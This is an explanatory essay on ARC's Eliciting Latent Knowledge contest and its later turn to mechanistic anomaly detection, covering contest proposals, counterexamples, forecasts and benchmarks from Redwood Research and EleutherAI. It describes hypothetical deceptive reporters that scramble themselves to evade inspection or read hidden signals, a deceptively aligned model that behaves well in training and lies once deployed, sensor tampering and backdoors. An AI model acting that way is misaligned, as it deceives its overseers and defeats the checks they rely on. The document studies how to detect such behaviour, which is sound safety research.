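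Another proposal had the predictor hand part of its work to an AI that reasons in human concepts. Lying to this helper would seem to make it less useful, since it would reason about the wrong situation. But the reporter could describe an invented room containing a computer, and say that everything depends on what the computer prints. If the reporter chose a program whose output the predictor needs, the helper would work out that output and be very useful, while believing almost nothing true about the vault.

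### The obfuscated human simulator

Trainers might be able to recognize a human simulator by the model of a person inside it. They could give the reporter's activations to another model and check whether the activations help that model predict other things about people, such as how they answer when uncertain. If so, the trainers would penalize the reporter.

The breaker answers with a scrambled simulator. Cryptographers study indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. ARC noted that researchers widely consider this possible, and that simpler kinds of scrambling would defeat each concrete proposal. Unscrambling the reporter can be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, and then its activations don't help the other model.

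Let *H* be the cost of a human simulator, *S* the cost of scrambling it and *T* the cost of the direct translator, all measured in whatever training penalizes. The scrambled simulator wins whenever

*H* + *S* < *T*,

and the breaker can choose a predictor that makes *T* as large as necessary. Two entrants had tried to repair ARC's penalty on reporters that suit many predictors by also penalizing reporters that somebody could easily adapt to suit many. The same scrambling defeats that repair.

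It is much less clear that ordinary training would produce a scrambled simulator. However, penalizing visible signs of human simulation pushes training in that direction, because hiding the signs lowers the loss just as removing their cause does. The difficulty therefore applies to any penalty based on inspecting the reporter, including penalties outside this family of proposals. Later formal results on hidden triggers in networks concern a closely related problem.

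### Relying on how the predictor stores facts

Marks proposed using continuity, by penalizing a reporter whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. With each attempt the screen goes up faster, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The translator answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator says that the diamond is gone in the ninth and safe in the tenth.

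To do this they need to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's activations in the two cases, but this could fail if the predictor describes the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the text but greatly changes its meaning. The translator's answers would then jump too, perhaps more than the simulator's. Requiring a smoother representation does not clearly help, because small differences in the world can have large effects. For example, a slightly different push can send a ball to a very different place a few seconds later. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

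Another family of proposals limits how many activations the reporter may read. The direct translator and the human simulator rely on different parts of the predictor, so some restriction might allow only the translator. If the reporter can choose what to read in each case, ARC's example of a robber who rigs the camera before stealing the diamond leads to much the same failure as before. Working out what people will believe may take fewer activations than working out what is true.

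If trainers instead fix in advance which activations the reporter reads for each question, those activations may contain nothing the translator can use. A predictor that keeps a running list of claims might store "the diamond is gone" in a different place each time, depending on which other claims it added first.

Trainers could also hide activations at random and train many reporters, hoping that some would receive enough information to translate but not enough to simulate. Suppose the translator needs 10,000 particular activations, the simulator needs 100, and each activation independently stays visible with probability 0.9999. The translator would then have everything it needs about 37% of the time, since 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37, compared with about 99% for the simulator. Nearly every selection that allows translation therefore also allows simulation, and hiding more activations would reduce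 the translator's chance by a far larger factor than the simulator's.

Abram Demski's proposal used the reporter to change the predictor's state. Trainers pick a question and an answer, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and "no". They find the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter give that answer, then rerun the rest of the predictor's computation. They then ask the reporter other questions, and people judge whether the answers make sense together. If the reporter reads the part of the predictor that represents the diamond, removing the diamond there should lead to sensible answers to the other questions.

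This works best when each answer depends on a few fixed variables, an assumption ARC had already given reasons to doubt. If the assumption fails, a bad reporter can monitor one small part of the predictor for a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. When it looks altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person answering under that supposition. Altering the signal is a much smaller change than convincingly removing a diamond from the predictor's model of the world, so the search for the smallest change selects it. The resulting answers sound plausible because the reporter computes what a person would find plausible.

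### Compressing the predictor's state

Two winning entries, one by Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and the other by an entrant called P, proposed placing a compressor between the predictor and the reporter to turn the predictor's state into a short summary. The summary must contain enough information to answer many questions, but too little for another model to reconstruct the footage. A human simulator starts from the footage, so it should not be able to answer questions using the summary.

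The breaker moves the simulation into the compressor, which still has access to everything. The compressor calculates the probability a person would assign to each possible set of answers, then encodes the chosen set in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is that set's probability. The summary meets both requirements because it contains only the answers, but those answers include the person's mistakes. The summary can be shorter than an honest one because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

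ARC was unsure of this counterexample. A naive compressor would have to consider every combination of answers, about 10³⁰ (2¹⁰⁰) for 100 yes-or-no questions. Shortcuts exist in some settings, but the breaker has to assume that one is available. ARC wrote that the approach "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder", and expected the best compressor in practice to translate in some places and imitate people in others. Astral Codex Ten used a version of this approach as its only example from the contest, and called the compressor that defeats it "heroically perverse".

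Of the six families, this one seems to have held up best in the contest. But a compressor that is only partly honest would not meet ARC's standard, because the owner could not tell which answers were honest.

### Growing the reporter along with the predictor

The remaining family starts with a predictor simple enough that honest translation is the simplest way to answer questions. Trainers then build a series of slightly better predictors, *M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ, each with its own reporter, *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₙ. They penalize the difference between each reporter and the one before it, not the total complexity of the final one. Switching from translation to simulation always requires a change at least as complex as a human model. If each step is small enough, updating the translator should require a smaller change.

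ARC pointed out that many machine-learning researchers hold an informal version of this hope. They expect a system trained early on to be honest to stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates.

The breaker looks for a step that cannot be small. In the Game of Life, one predictor might track individual cells, while another tracks gliders, the small patterns that move diagonally across the grid. ARC calls these different "modes" of prediction, and there may be nothing halfway between them. A predictor can still move smoothly from one to the other by averaging their forecasts,

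forecast = (1 − *w*) × (old mode) + *w* × (new mode),

and raising *w* gradually from zero. The forecasts change smoothly, but an honest reporter needs a complete translator for the new mode as soon as that mode exists. The costs might look like this, in made-up units of complexity:

| Change in the predictor | Cost of translating it | Cost of simulating a person instead |
|---|---|---|
| Small improvement to the old mode | 5 | 100 |
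| New mode added at *w* = 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 |

Training keeps the reporter honest through any number of changes like the one in the first row. When the new mode appears, it is easier to keep the old translator and simulate a person wherever the predictor uses the new mode. The reporter is then honest about some of what the predictor knows and dishonest about the rest. As *w* grows, the dishonest part comes to dominate, and no later training step favors a return to honesty.

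A builder could reply that a good predictor would learn to convert between its modes, because it might simulate one region in terms of gliders and need the cells at the edge. The reporter could reuse that conversion. ARC answered that the breaker can assume the predictor does better by spending the resources conversion would take on improving the new mode instead. This is another pessimistic assumption, and it could well be false for real networks, which have to make many kinds of knowledge work together. Researchers could measure how often real networks change abruptly in this way, so this counterexample is easier to test than most of the others.

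Other entrants proposed training a model on the verdicts of increasingly careful human judges, *H*(1), *H*(2), …, *H*(*N*), in the hope that it would continue the sequence to the truth. The model might instead learn to imitate a judge *H*(*M*), with *M* greater than *N*, who is better than any in the training data but could still be fooled by a clever enough plan. Labelling each verdict with the judge's number avoids this, but when somebody enters a number that no real judge could have, the model may treat the number as a mistake and answer accordingly. Evaluation-conditioned training, the 2026 proposal to train under stricter and looser overseers, uses a similar idea.

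### Why so many entries were alike

ARC was impressed by the number and quality of the submissions, which included several perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to it. But most submissions explored approaches ARC had also considered, and it wrote that "we underestimated how much convergence there would be". Its list of prize-winning families has 29 entries, counting each team once, and 16 of them propose a reporter that is useful to another AI.

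One explanation is that few approaches exist and people had already found most of them. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next. If ARC had thought of 20 approaches and the entrants of 10, with 9 in common, the estimated total would be 20 × 10 / 9, or about 22, and ARC would already have seen nearly all of them.

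The estimate works only if the two catches are independent, and these were not. All the entrants had the same report, which explained the problem through two reporters and worked through several failed strategies. They also had the same advice to look inside the model and the same list of counterexamples to beat. Some borrowed directly from each other. David Dalrymple, who won a retroactive prize, commented on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. Another entrant posted two rough proposals, which ARC thought its existing counterexamples were already meant to cover.

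Entrants also had only a few weeks. Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours, including time spent understanding the report. People with so little time tend to find the ideas closest to their starting point. The convergence is therefore fairly good evidence that there is no easy fix close to ARC's framing of the problem, but it doesn't show much about ideas that would need a different framing or years of work.

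The counterexamples are also alike. Scrambling, random stories, hidden activations and discrete modes all work because simulating a person can take much less computation than translating, the same assumption that had defeated most of ARC's own penalties. The breaker at least had to assume more to defeat the prize-winning entries, for example that a message is easy to hide in a consistent story. A worst-case method has to work even when all these assumptions hold, so the extra ones matter mainly in practice, where each makes failure somewhat less likely.

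### Attempts to show that the problem is too hard

Demski also asked whether a worst-case solution could exist, given that ARC allows translation to become arbitrarily complex. If that complexity has no limit, no training process could be guaranteed to find the translator. He looked for a limit by trying three definitions of what a predictor knows.

Under the loosest definition, a predictor knows anything that can be inferred from its activity. A predictor that knows how some dominoes are standing would therefore also know how they will fall, even if it has never worked this out. An honest reporter might then need unlimited computation to work out everything the predictor knows.

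The second definition considers programs that read a full record of the predictor's computation. Such a program may decline to answer a question, but must be right whenever it does answer. Let *K* be its length and *T* its running time. The predictor has "L-knowledge" of a fact in a particular case if some program of this kind answers in that case and

*K* + log *T* < *L*.

The definition correctly implies that somebody with an encrypted book does not usefully know its contents, because any program that decrypted the book would run for too long. The option to decline matters because a predictor may know a fact in some cases and not in others. But a low *L* means only that an honest program exists and runs reasonably fast, and training might still fail to find it.

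Demski's narrowest definition requires the predictor to know that it knows. He hoped this requirement would make the program easier to find, but he had no idea how to formalize it. He did not estimate the probability that ELK is solvable.

Christiano replied that translation can become arbitrarily complex without becoming arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. A translator that always had 0.1% of the predictor's complexity would grow without limit, and developers could still afford it. On ARC's informal criterion, under which a predictor knows only what it uses to lower its loss, there is some hope that

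complexity of translator ≤ complexity of predictor + *c*,

where *c* depends only on the human model. This would keep honesty within ARC's budget. It would not make training prefer honesty, because a human simulator costs only about *c*.

He also said he knew of no case that seemed impossible, and that arguments for impossibility very often depended on murky cases where it was unclear whether the model knew the answer. If somebody found an impossible case, he would want to refine the problem statement. That is reasonable for a problem without a formal definition, but it makes his optimism hard to refute, because a successful impossibility argument could lead him to narrow the problem instead of lowering his odds of a solution.

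*Implications of automated ontology identification* contains an argument of the kind he had in mind. It describes a hypothetical algorithm that learns a concept from easy examples. The algorithm guarantees that the resulting reporter says "yes" only when "yes" is true, and that it correctly settles at least one case beyond the examples. People could add that case to the examples and run the algorithm again. Repeating this forever would seem to produce a reporter that could apply the concept to anything.

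One example discussed with the argument is surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. The dog seems perfectly healthy but starves, because its molecules have the wrong handedness to use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be fine. Examples of ordinary healthy dogs do not seem to contain the information that mirroring matters for dogs but not for diamonds. An algorithm that got both cases right would apparently need information about what people care about, and the argument's conclusion is that such an algorithm probably cannot exist.

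Commenters found gaps in this argument. An algorithm might keep settling new cases forever without reaching the interesting ones, for example by learning to handle the same text with more and more blank spaces at the end. A reporter could also decline to answer ambiguous questions, and the owner could choose plans for which the answer is clear. The argument's proponents acknowledged that they had not formally proved impossibility. The dog example is also less of a problem for ELK than it looks, because "Will the dog be able to eat?" is unambiguous, and an honest answer would be enough to reject the surgery.

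### Soares's criticism and Christiano's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, doubted that ELK addressed the main danger in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new domains while its alignment does not, which he calls the "sharp left turn".

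Soares thought this would cause two problems for a reporter. First, the AI might gain its new abilities from somewhere other than gradient descent, much as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes, so training could not easily correct whatever the reporter revealed. Second, the AI's concepts might suddenly become unreadable. He compared this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. Researchers might understand vision very well, then find their tools of little use when one species began to do abstract mathematics. A reporter that kept up would have to become far more capable, and somebody would have to keep it honest as it did.

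Soares wrote his criticism as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of ELK and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals. He gave no odds that ELK is solvable. He mainly doubted whether people were working on the hardest part, and he said that reliably getting truthful answers from an AI after such a leap would be an enormous advance.

Christiano replied that abilities could indeed come from outside gradient descent, and listed four ways this could happen. An AI might search for good policies internally, patterns of thought might compete inside it, it might reason about how to think better, or it might deploy new algorithms. He thought some of these were real problems but saw no reason to believe that any was fatal. He thought that internal search was much like gradient descent happening inside the model, and that an AI that was aligned so far would try to stay aligned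 as it improved itself. ARC also intended to update the reporter at every training step, so that it would never have to interpret a fully developed and unfamiliar model all at once.

Christiano's main complaint was that the sharp left turn was too vague to use. ARC wanted examples of particular computations that would make ELK fail, and when he tried to construct them from Soares's description, he found nothing decisive. Another commenter objected that making a problem concrete may be the hardest part of solving it, and that a group that works only on concrete failures will miss the rest. Christiano replied that a deep obstacle should show up in particular cases. He said existing strategies failed for more basic reasons, so the sharp left turn did not summarize any observed pattern of failures.

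Christiano's demand for examples is fair, since an objection that applies equally to every proposal cannot help anyone choose between them. But Soares's first problem involves an AI that learns while it runs, which is a case of learned optimization, and ARC had done little work on that. Christiano's confidence about such cases depended on his expectation that the same methods would work for them, and he said that some of this was hard to discuss before a method existed.

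A different doubt was whether honest answers would be enough. *Is ELK enough?* considers a plan in which the AI builds a second AI, which later tampers with the sensors. A predictor that avoids unnecessary computation might stop tracking the vault in detail once the second AI exists. It would then never represent the tampering, so even an honest reporter could not reveal it. The owner would have to ask something more general, such as whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. If this is right, even a complete solution to ELK would protect only owners who ask such questions.

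### What odds people gave

Very few people assessed whether eliciting latent knowledge was solvable. Karnofsky urged others to enter the contest even if they had no chance of a job at ARC, which was using it mainly to find researchers. He argued that uncertainty about how hard alignment is was holding back other useful work, such as funding and policy, and that the contest was an unusually self-contained way to learn about that difficulty. He said it was unclear how much the problem would matter in practice, and gave no probability of a solution. His own proposals met the standard for $15,000, but he said afterwards that none of them excited him as real progress on alignment, though he felt he had achieved his aim of understanding the problem.

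In a July 2022 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave no odds of his own that eliciting latent knowledge is solvable. He thought many of ARC's objections would strike readers as speculative, nitpicky or bizarre, but presented this as a necessary part of preparing for the worst case. He quoted Mark Xu, who co-wrote ARC's report. In April, after about nine months of work on the problem, Xu had written that a solution to the entire problem in the worst case was still plausible, "maybe 1/3rd chance?"

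That is lower than the 50% Christiano had given in December, but it comes from a different person, and ARC had not published an earlier figure for Xu. It is a little unclear whether Xu meant the chance that a solution exists or the chance that ARC would find one. The question mark suggests he did not intend the figure to be precise.

His reasons do fit a modest fall. He wrote that ARC had mostly ruled out a "simple trick", but that it had not hit anything like a core obstruction. Suppose that someone starts at 50% and attributes half of that to the possibility of a simple trick. Ruling out simple tricks removes 25 points and leaves 25 points for harder solutions against 50 for no solution, which gives

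25 / (25 + 50) = 1/3.

Xu did not say he reasoned this way, and a different split would give a different number. He expected ARC to keep aiming at the full problem until its core intuitions about why ELK should be possible proved wrong, or until it had worked for a long time without tangible progress.

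## Why did ARC turn to detecting anomalies in a model's reasoning?

ARC's penalties and the best contest entries worked only if honesty was less demanding than human simulation by some measure. In November 2022, ARC set out an approach that avoids this comparison. Developers would find out why the predictor normally forecasts a safe-looking diamond, then check whether the same reason explains that forecast for each new plan the AI proposes. ARC called the general task mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output that a model produces for a different internal reason than usual.

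In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Anomaly detection grew out of that idea, but it examines the predictor's own forecasts and does not need a reporter.

### The normal reason for a safe-looking diamond

Developers start with cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and they are confident that it really does. In the predictor's forecasts for these cases, millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, cameras at different angles show it in the same place, and its shape and position hardly change from one frame to the next. Something inside the predictor must produce this very specific pattern.

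ARC wanted to explain why a predictor forecasts that a diamond will stay put by referring only to the model's weights and inputs, because once training ends, the weights alone determine what the model does with an input. An explanation that training rewarded the predictor for matching reality, where diamonds stay put, does not meet that requirement. A very simple predictor might have a variable for each object and keep each object's properties constant. A predictor that simulates physics would need a longer explanation, in which cameras pick up light reflected from atoms and the atoms' arrangement does not change. ARC did not expect anyone to be able to prove from such a model's weights that it forecasts stable diamonds. It hoped for something weaker than a proof, which it was still trying to define in 2022.

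Suppose the normal reason is the account in terms of light and atoms, and a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but the light in the later frames comes from different atoms. The frames now match because the robber studied the diamond and built something that looks like it. The normal reason also doesn't apply if the robber feeds the cameras a false picture, since light from the vault no longer determines what they show.

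ARC argues that even if the robber replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom replica, the camera no longer shows a diamond for the normal reason. The atoms in a diamond usually stay in place because they return to their positions after small disturbances. The robbery is an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement survives only because somebody planned it that way. ARC therefore thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond while the camera keeps showing a diamond for the normal reason. If an action did leave the normal reason intact, people could plausibly define it as "not stealing the diamond".

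Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids having to reward honesty because it produces no answers to score. Scoring a reporter's answers could not separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead requires an explanation of the predictor's forecast, and a model of what people would believe does not help explain that forecast unless the predictor itself uses one. People still have to supply clean cases, but they never have to label cases they cannot understand.

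An anomaly detector only shows the owner whether one appearance has its usual cause, whereas a reporter was supposed to answer any question about the vault. The approach also replaces the problem of finding a good loss function with that of finding explanations, which may be just as hard.

The approach could also fail if the predictor's idea of a stable object differs from the human one. Some mechanism might look like object permanence in every training case and also produce a stable picture during an unusual theft, so the same explanation would cover both the training cases and the theft. ARC guards against this by considering many partial explanations of the training data and accepting a plan only if every one of them covers it.

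### What the algorithm flags

ARC states the general problem using a function *f*, which runs the model on an input and measures some property of the output, such as whether the diamond looks safe. Let *D* be the clean training set and E[*f*] the average of *f* over *D*. For a new input *x*\*, the question is how much of the deviation

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the reasons that make *f* vary within *D*, and how much comes from new ones. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are unlike the training inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection would accept a strange input that the model handles in the usual way, and would flag an innocent-looking input that it handles differently.

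A real network probably has many separate reasons for forecasting a safe-looking diamond. Some of them may be bad even if the training set contains no tampering, because the predictor may still give tampering a small probability in those cases. Developers cannot tell which reasons are bad. But if they prepared the data carefully, they may be confident that the bad reasons together account for no more than a small share, ε, of the effect. ARC's algorithm relies on this:

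1. Find an explanation of why the diamond usually looks safe in the clean data, and divide it into separate reasons.
2. Choose an ε larger than the share that bad reasons could account for.
3. Consider every set of reasons that still explains at least 1 − ε of the effect. Any of these sets might be the complete set of good reasons.
4. For a new input, work out how much of the safe appearance each set explains, and take the lowest figure.
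5. Treat the input as suspicious if the lowest figure is small.

In the simplest case the reasons never overlap, and reason *k* makes the diamond look safe with probability *p*ₖ. A set *S* then passes step 3 if

sum of *p*ₖ over *S* ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ).

Suppose the predictor has five reasons: nobody comes near the vault (0.60), the lock holds (0.25), an alarm scares the robber away (0.10), a guard steps in (0.04), or the camera shows a false picture (0.01). Developers see the probabilities but do not know what the reasons mean. They set ε to 0.02.

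The probabilities of the five reasons add up to 1, so a set must add up to at least 0.98. Only the full set and the set without the false picture pass, the latter with 0.99. Every other set leaves out the guard or something more common, so it adds up to at most 0.96.

| Why the diamond looks safe on the new input | Share explained by all five reasons | Share explained without the false picture | Lowest share |
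|---|---|---|---|
| The lock holds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A guard steps in | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The camera shows a false picture | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The algorithm therefore flags an input only if it depends on the false picture, and no one has to identify that picture as the bad reason.

In this example, ε has to be at least 0.01 and less than 0.04. If developers set it to 0.005, the algorithm cannot leave anything out, so tampering passes. If they set it to 0.04, the algorithm can also leave out the guard, so it flags some honest plans. Developers can find a value that works only because every good reason is more common than all the bad ones combined.

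In an extreme case ARC gives, a billion kinds of object permanence each explain a billionth of the effect and ε is also a billionth, so the algorithm cannot distinguish any one kind from tampering. ARC thought such false alarms would be mild and manageable. Developers could choose a smaller ε, or ask the AI for plans in which the diamond looks safe for the usual mix of reasons.

What counts as a separate reason matters more. ARC wants leaving out a reason to resemble leaving out a term from a sum. If the algorithm could instead leave out any set of cases, then for almost any new input it could leave out just the cases that closely resemble that input. The remaining explanation would account for the training data almost as well but would not cover the new input, so the algorithm would flag nearly every new input. The method therefore depends on a theory of how explanations divide into parts,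 which ARC did not yet have.

### Honest plans can be abnormal too

The main difficulty is that good plans may also be new. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in the training data, and the AI then stops its first robber with a clever defence. The diamond really is safe, but not for the normal reason, which was that nobody tried to take it. An algorithm sensitive enough to detect tampering may also detect this difference, and ARC acknowledged that it might flag the defence just as it would flag a false picture.

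This affects many of the tasks people would most want an advanced AI to do. If no drug has ever cured a certain disease, a new one cannot work for the normal reason. However, there may be a normal reason why healthy patients pass medical tests, and a patient cured by the new drug could pass for that same reason. The detector's output would need to depend only on how the patient's health affects the tests, and not on how the patient became healthy.

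ARC suggested using two sensors to make this kind of distinction. In its example, a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate underneath measures its weight. The causes of the two readings can be traced back to the most recent one they share. Whether nobody came or the AI stopped a robber, that shared cause is the fact that the diamond is safe. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the shared cause is the robber, and neither reading depends on whether the diamond is safe.

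The algorithm uses covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. Suppose that the diamond is safe in 90% of the training cases and that both sensors are always right. Both then read "safe" in 90% of cases. If the readings were unrelated, both would read "safe" in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. The covariance is the difference,

0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09,

and an explanation of the training data has to account for it.

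ARC's revised algorithm considers partial explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the cases in which both sensors read "safe" on the training data. The revision adds the requirement that they account for each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among those that meet both conditions, the algorithm looks for the one that explains the least about why the sensors agree.

When a robber has tampered with both sensors, such an explanation can include the separate facts that he altered the camera and that he altered the plate, but leave out the fact that tampering makes the two readings vary together, because tampering contributes almost nothing to their agreement in training. The explanation then covers each reading but not their agreement, so the algorithm flags the plan.

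If the plan instead protects the diamond with a clever defence, the explanation has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, because without that link it could not account for either sensor's reading. It also has to include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between sensors, which accounts for nearly all the agreement in training. Together these links explain why the sensors agree on the new input, so the algorithm accepts the plan.

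ARC considered this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but had mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations work. The remedy also requires that the clean training cases include some in which the diamond goes missing, because a sensor that always gives the same reading has no covariance with anything. The method cannot help an owner who has only one simple sensor, because a single reading gives no way to separate the diamond's safety from the reading's other causes.

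ARC thought the approach would be valuable even without a remedy. An AI could still use strategies that no human understands, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason. In some other applications, it might be enough to flag every unusual case for people to examine. One example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. ARC imagines a model that wants to produce paperclips and predicts videos accurately in training to survive. Once deployed, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model are active in both cases, but its answers vary with what it believes during training and with what is useful to say during the rebellion. Developers who flagged the first false answer could shut the model down and retrain it, unless even a temporary shutdown would be a catastrophe.

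### How the forecast for 2022 turned out

In December 2021, Christiano estimated a 25% chance that progress within a year would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem. He and his colleagues were also optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022.

In November 2022, ARC wrote that over the past year it had "shifted to focusing almost entirely on this approach". Its work was now on three open problems:

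- defining precisely what an explanation of a model's behaviour is
- using explanations to detect anomalies
- finding explanations for the behaviours that matter

ARC was spending about a third of its research on defining explanations and another third on using them. Its work on using them had started with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a special input triggers. It studied these only in models simple enough for its existing methods to predict how much the output varies. ARC thought finding explanations would be quite hard and might not be possible.

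The forecast of significant progress seems to have come true. In 2021, the idea of examining reasons was vague and had no algorithm. A year later, ARC had a formal setting, a proposed algorithm, a serious case in which the algorithm fails and a possible repair. As ARC had expected, its difficulties also changed, from finding a loss that favours the translator to finding a definition of "explanation".

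Christiano's 25% forecast is harder to score. ARC made a large change by concentrating almost all its work on one approach, but that approach was already its favourite. ARC had neither a solution nor a clear reason to think that none exists. The more natural reading is that progress was significant but did not qualitatively change the picture, so the less likely outcome did not happen. ARC did not score the forecast, and Christiano's wording leaves room for disagreement.

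Forecasters often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the natural reading, the event did not happen, and Christiano's 25% forecast scores 0.25² ≈ 0.06. If the event did happen, it scores 0.75² ≈ 0.56. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 either way. Christiano therefore did well on the natural reading, though one forecast is very little evidence of how reliable he is.

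None of this changed the odds of a worst-case solution much. ARC said it was tentatively optimistic that anomaly detection would solve ELK if it could find the necessary explanations. It added that failing to find them would not be too discouraging, because the cases in which its methods for finding explanations failed looked like cases in which gradient descent could not learn an honest reporter even from correct labels. If so, every approach to ELK would face the same obstacle, and ARC would have to deal with it anyway.

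### Why existing models are a better test of anomaly detection than of ELK

Christiano, who wrote up the approach for ARC, hoped other researchers would test it on real networks. He recommended working on anomaly detection rather than directly on ELK. He thought anomaly detection was already difficult in existing models, but the hard form of ELK did not arise in them.

An instance of ELK is hard when the human simulator is easier to learn than the direct translator. This is most likely when the predictor understands the world much better than people do. ARC saw very little reason to expect this difficulty in small test worlds, where training a model on labelled examples alone would probably work. A researcher who got honest answers this way would learn little about the hard case.

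Anomaly detection can be difficult even when the model knows nothing that people do not. The task requires only a model that can produce the same output in two ways and a detector that has examples of only one. For example, a language model writing a story might have a character answer a question wrongly because the model does not know the answer, or because it knows the answer but thinks the character does not. Given many examples of the first case, a good detector should flag the second.

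ARC also described a test in the Game of Life. Two sensors report whether the cells at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75) are alive. In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes 200 steps to cover the 50 cells. In the anomalous cases, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. ARC expected this to be easy as an ELK problem but far from trivial for a method that relies on explanations. It thought an explanation-based solution would be fairly likely to carry over to harder cases of ELK.

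Backdoors offer the cleanest test of whether a defender can tell mechanisms apart. An attacker trains a model to behave normally on clean inputs and abnormally on inputs that contain a trigger. The defender knows the clean data and has to recognize a triggered input when it arrives, which is much easier than inspecting a model for a backdoor in advance. Researchers can make the test harder by requiring the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to build the backdoor. ARC said it would become meaningfully more optimistic about telling mechanisms apart if defenders could reliably win this harder version.

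Christiano's claim was about the models of 2022, so it does not rule out hard instances of ELK in later models. Assuming there are none becomes less safe as models get stronger.

### The measurement tampering benchmark

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, built the first large set of tests. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four collections of texts in which several measurements suggest that something good has happened. In one collection, each text is a short Python program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. The program then checks the vault's shine and hardness and whether its description contains the word "Diamond". Some programs remove the diamond and alter the checks so that they still pass.

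Each collection has a trusted part with no tampering and a larger untrusted part with some tampering. The diamond programs have 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted examples, all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there. In another 10%, all the measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to use it to separate these two groups without any labelled examples of tampering.

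They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table also gives the underlying model's AUROC for predicting individual measurements, since a model that cannot predict them may not have learned much about tampering.

| Collection | What the measurements are | How well the model predicted them | Results of the detectors |
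|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Properties that a program prints | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI's profits | What an auditor would find | 0.92 | Three techniques beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
| Text properties | Features of a rewritten text | 0.84 | The best technique clearly beat the baselines but was far from the ceiling |
| Correctness of programs | Whether test cases pass | 0.77 | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

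Christiano helped design two of the techniques. One trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on cases where the measurements disagree. The hope is that the activations during failed tampering resemble those during successful tampering. This technique performed best on the stories and on text properties. The other, exclusion fine-tuning, trains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out some of the untrusted cases. It roughly implements ARC's idea that one underlying fact should explain why sensors agree. It performed poorly on the stories.

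The failure on program correctness is weak evidence against anomaly detection, because the model was already poor at predicting the measurements. In that collection and the one on text properties, partial tampering also leaves no strong evidence, so researchers could not expect a probe for such evidence to do well. The successes are limited too, because Redwood's examples came from a fixed set and nobody was searching for tampering that the detectors would miss. A planner that searches for plans that look safe would in effect be searching for such tampering, even without any intention to deceive.

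### Detectors that worked on one model and failed on another

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran a longer series of experiments on "quirky" language models. Its researchers trained each model to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's rule makes the first digit of the sum one too high. The researchers gave the anomaly detector only easy questions that mention Alice, then tested whether it could tell Alice's cases from Bob's on hard questions. The step from easy to hard imitates ELK, where people can check only the easy cases.

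EleutherAI's *MAD research update* (MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection) reports that a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 in the first tests. But it could have succeeded just by checking for the name "Alice". The researchers therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. On Mistral 7B, a small open model, the best detector then averaged 0.87 when it had to judge each case as it arrived, and 0.94 when it could examine the whole unlabelled test set together. The lower figure matters more for preventing a catastrophe, since an owner who waits to collect many examples of tampering may already have lost the diamond.

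In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) extended the tests to a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B. They took trusted examples from the easiest quarter of the questions and test examples from the hardest quarter. Their detectors used many kinds of information from inside the models. The simplest measured how far a new input's activations were from the average for trusted inputs, adjusting for how much each activation normally varies. Others estimated how much the answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced.

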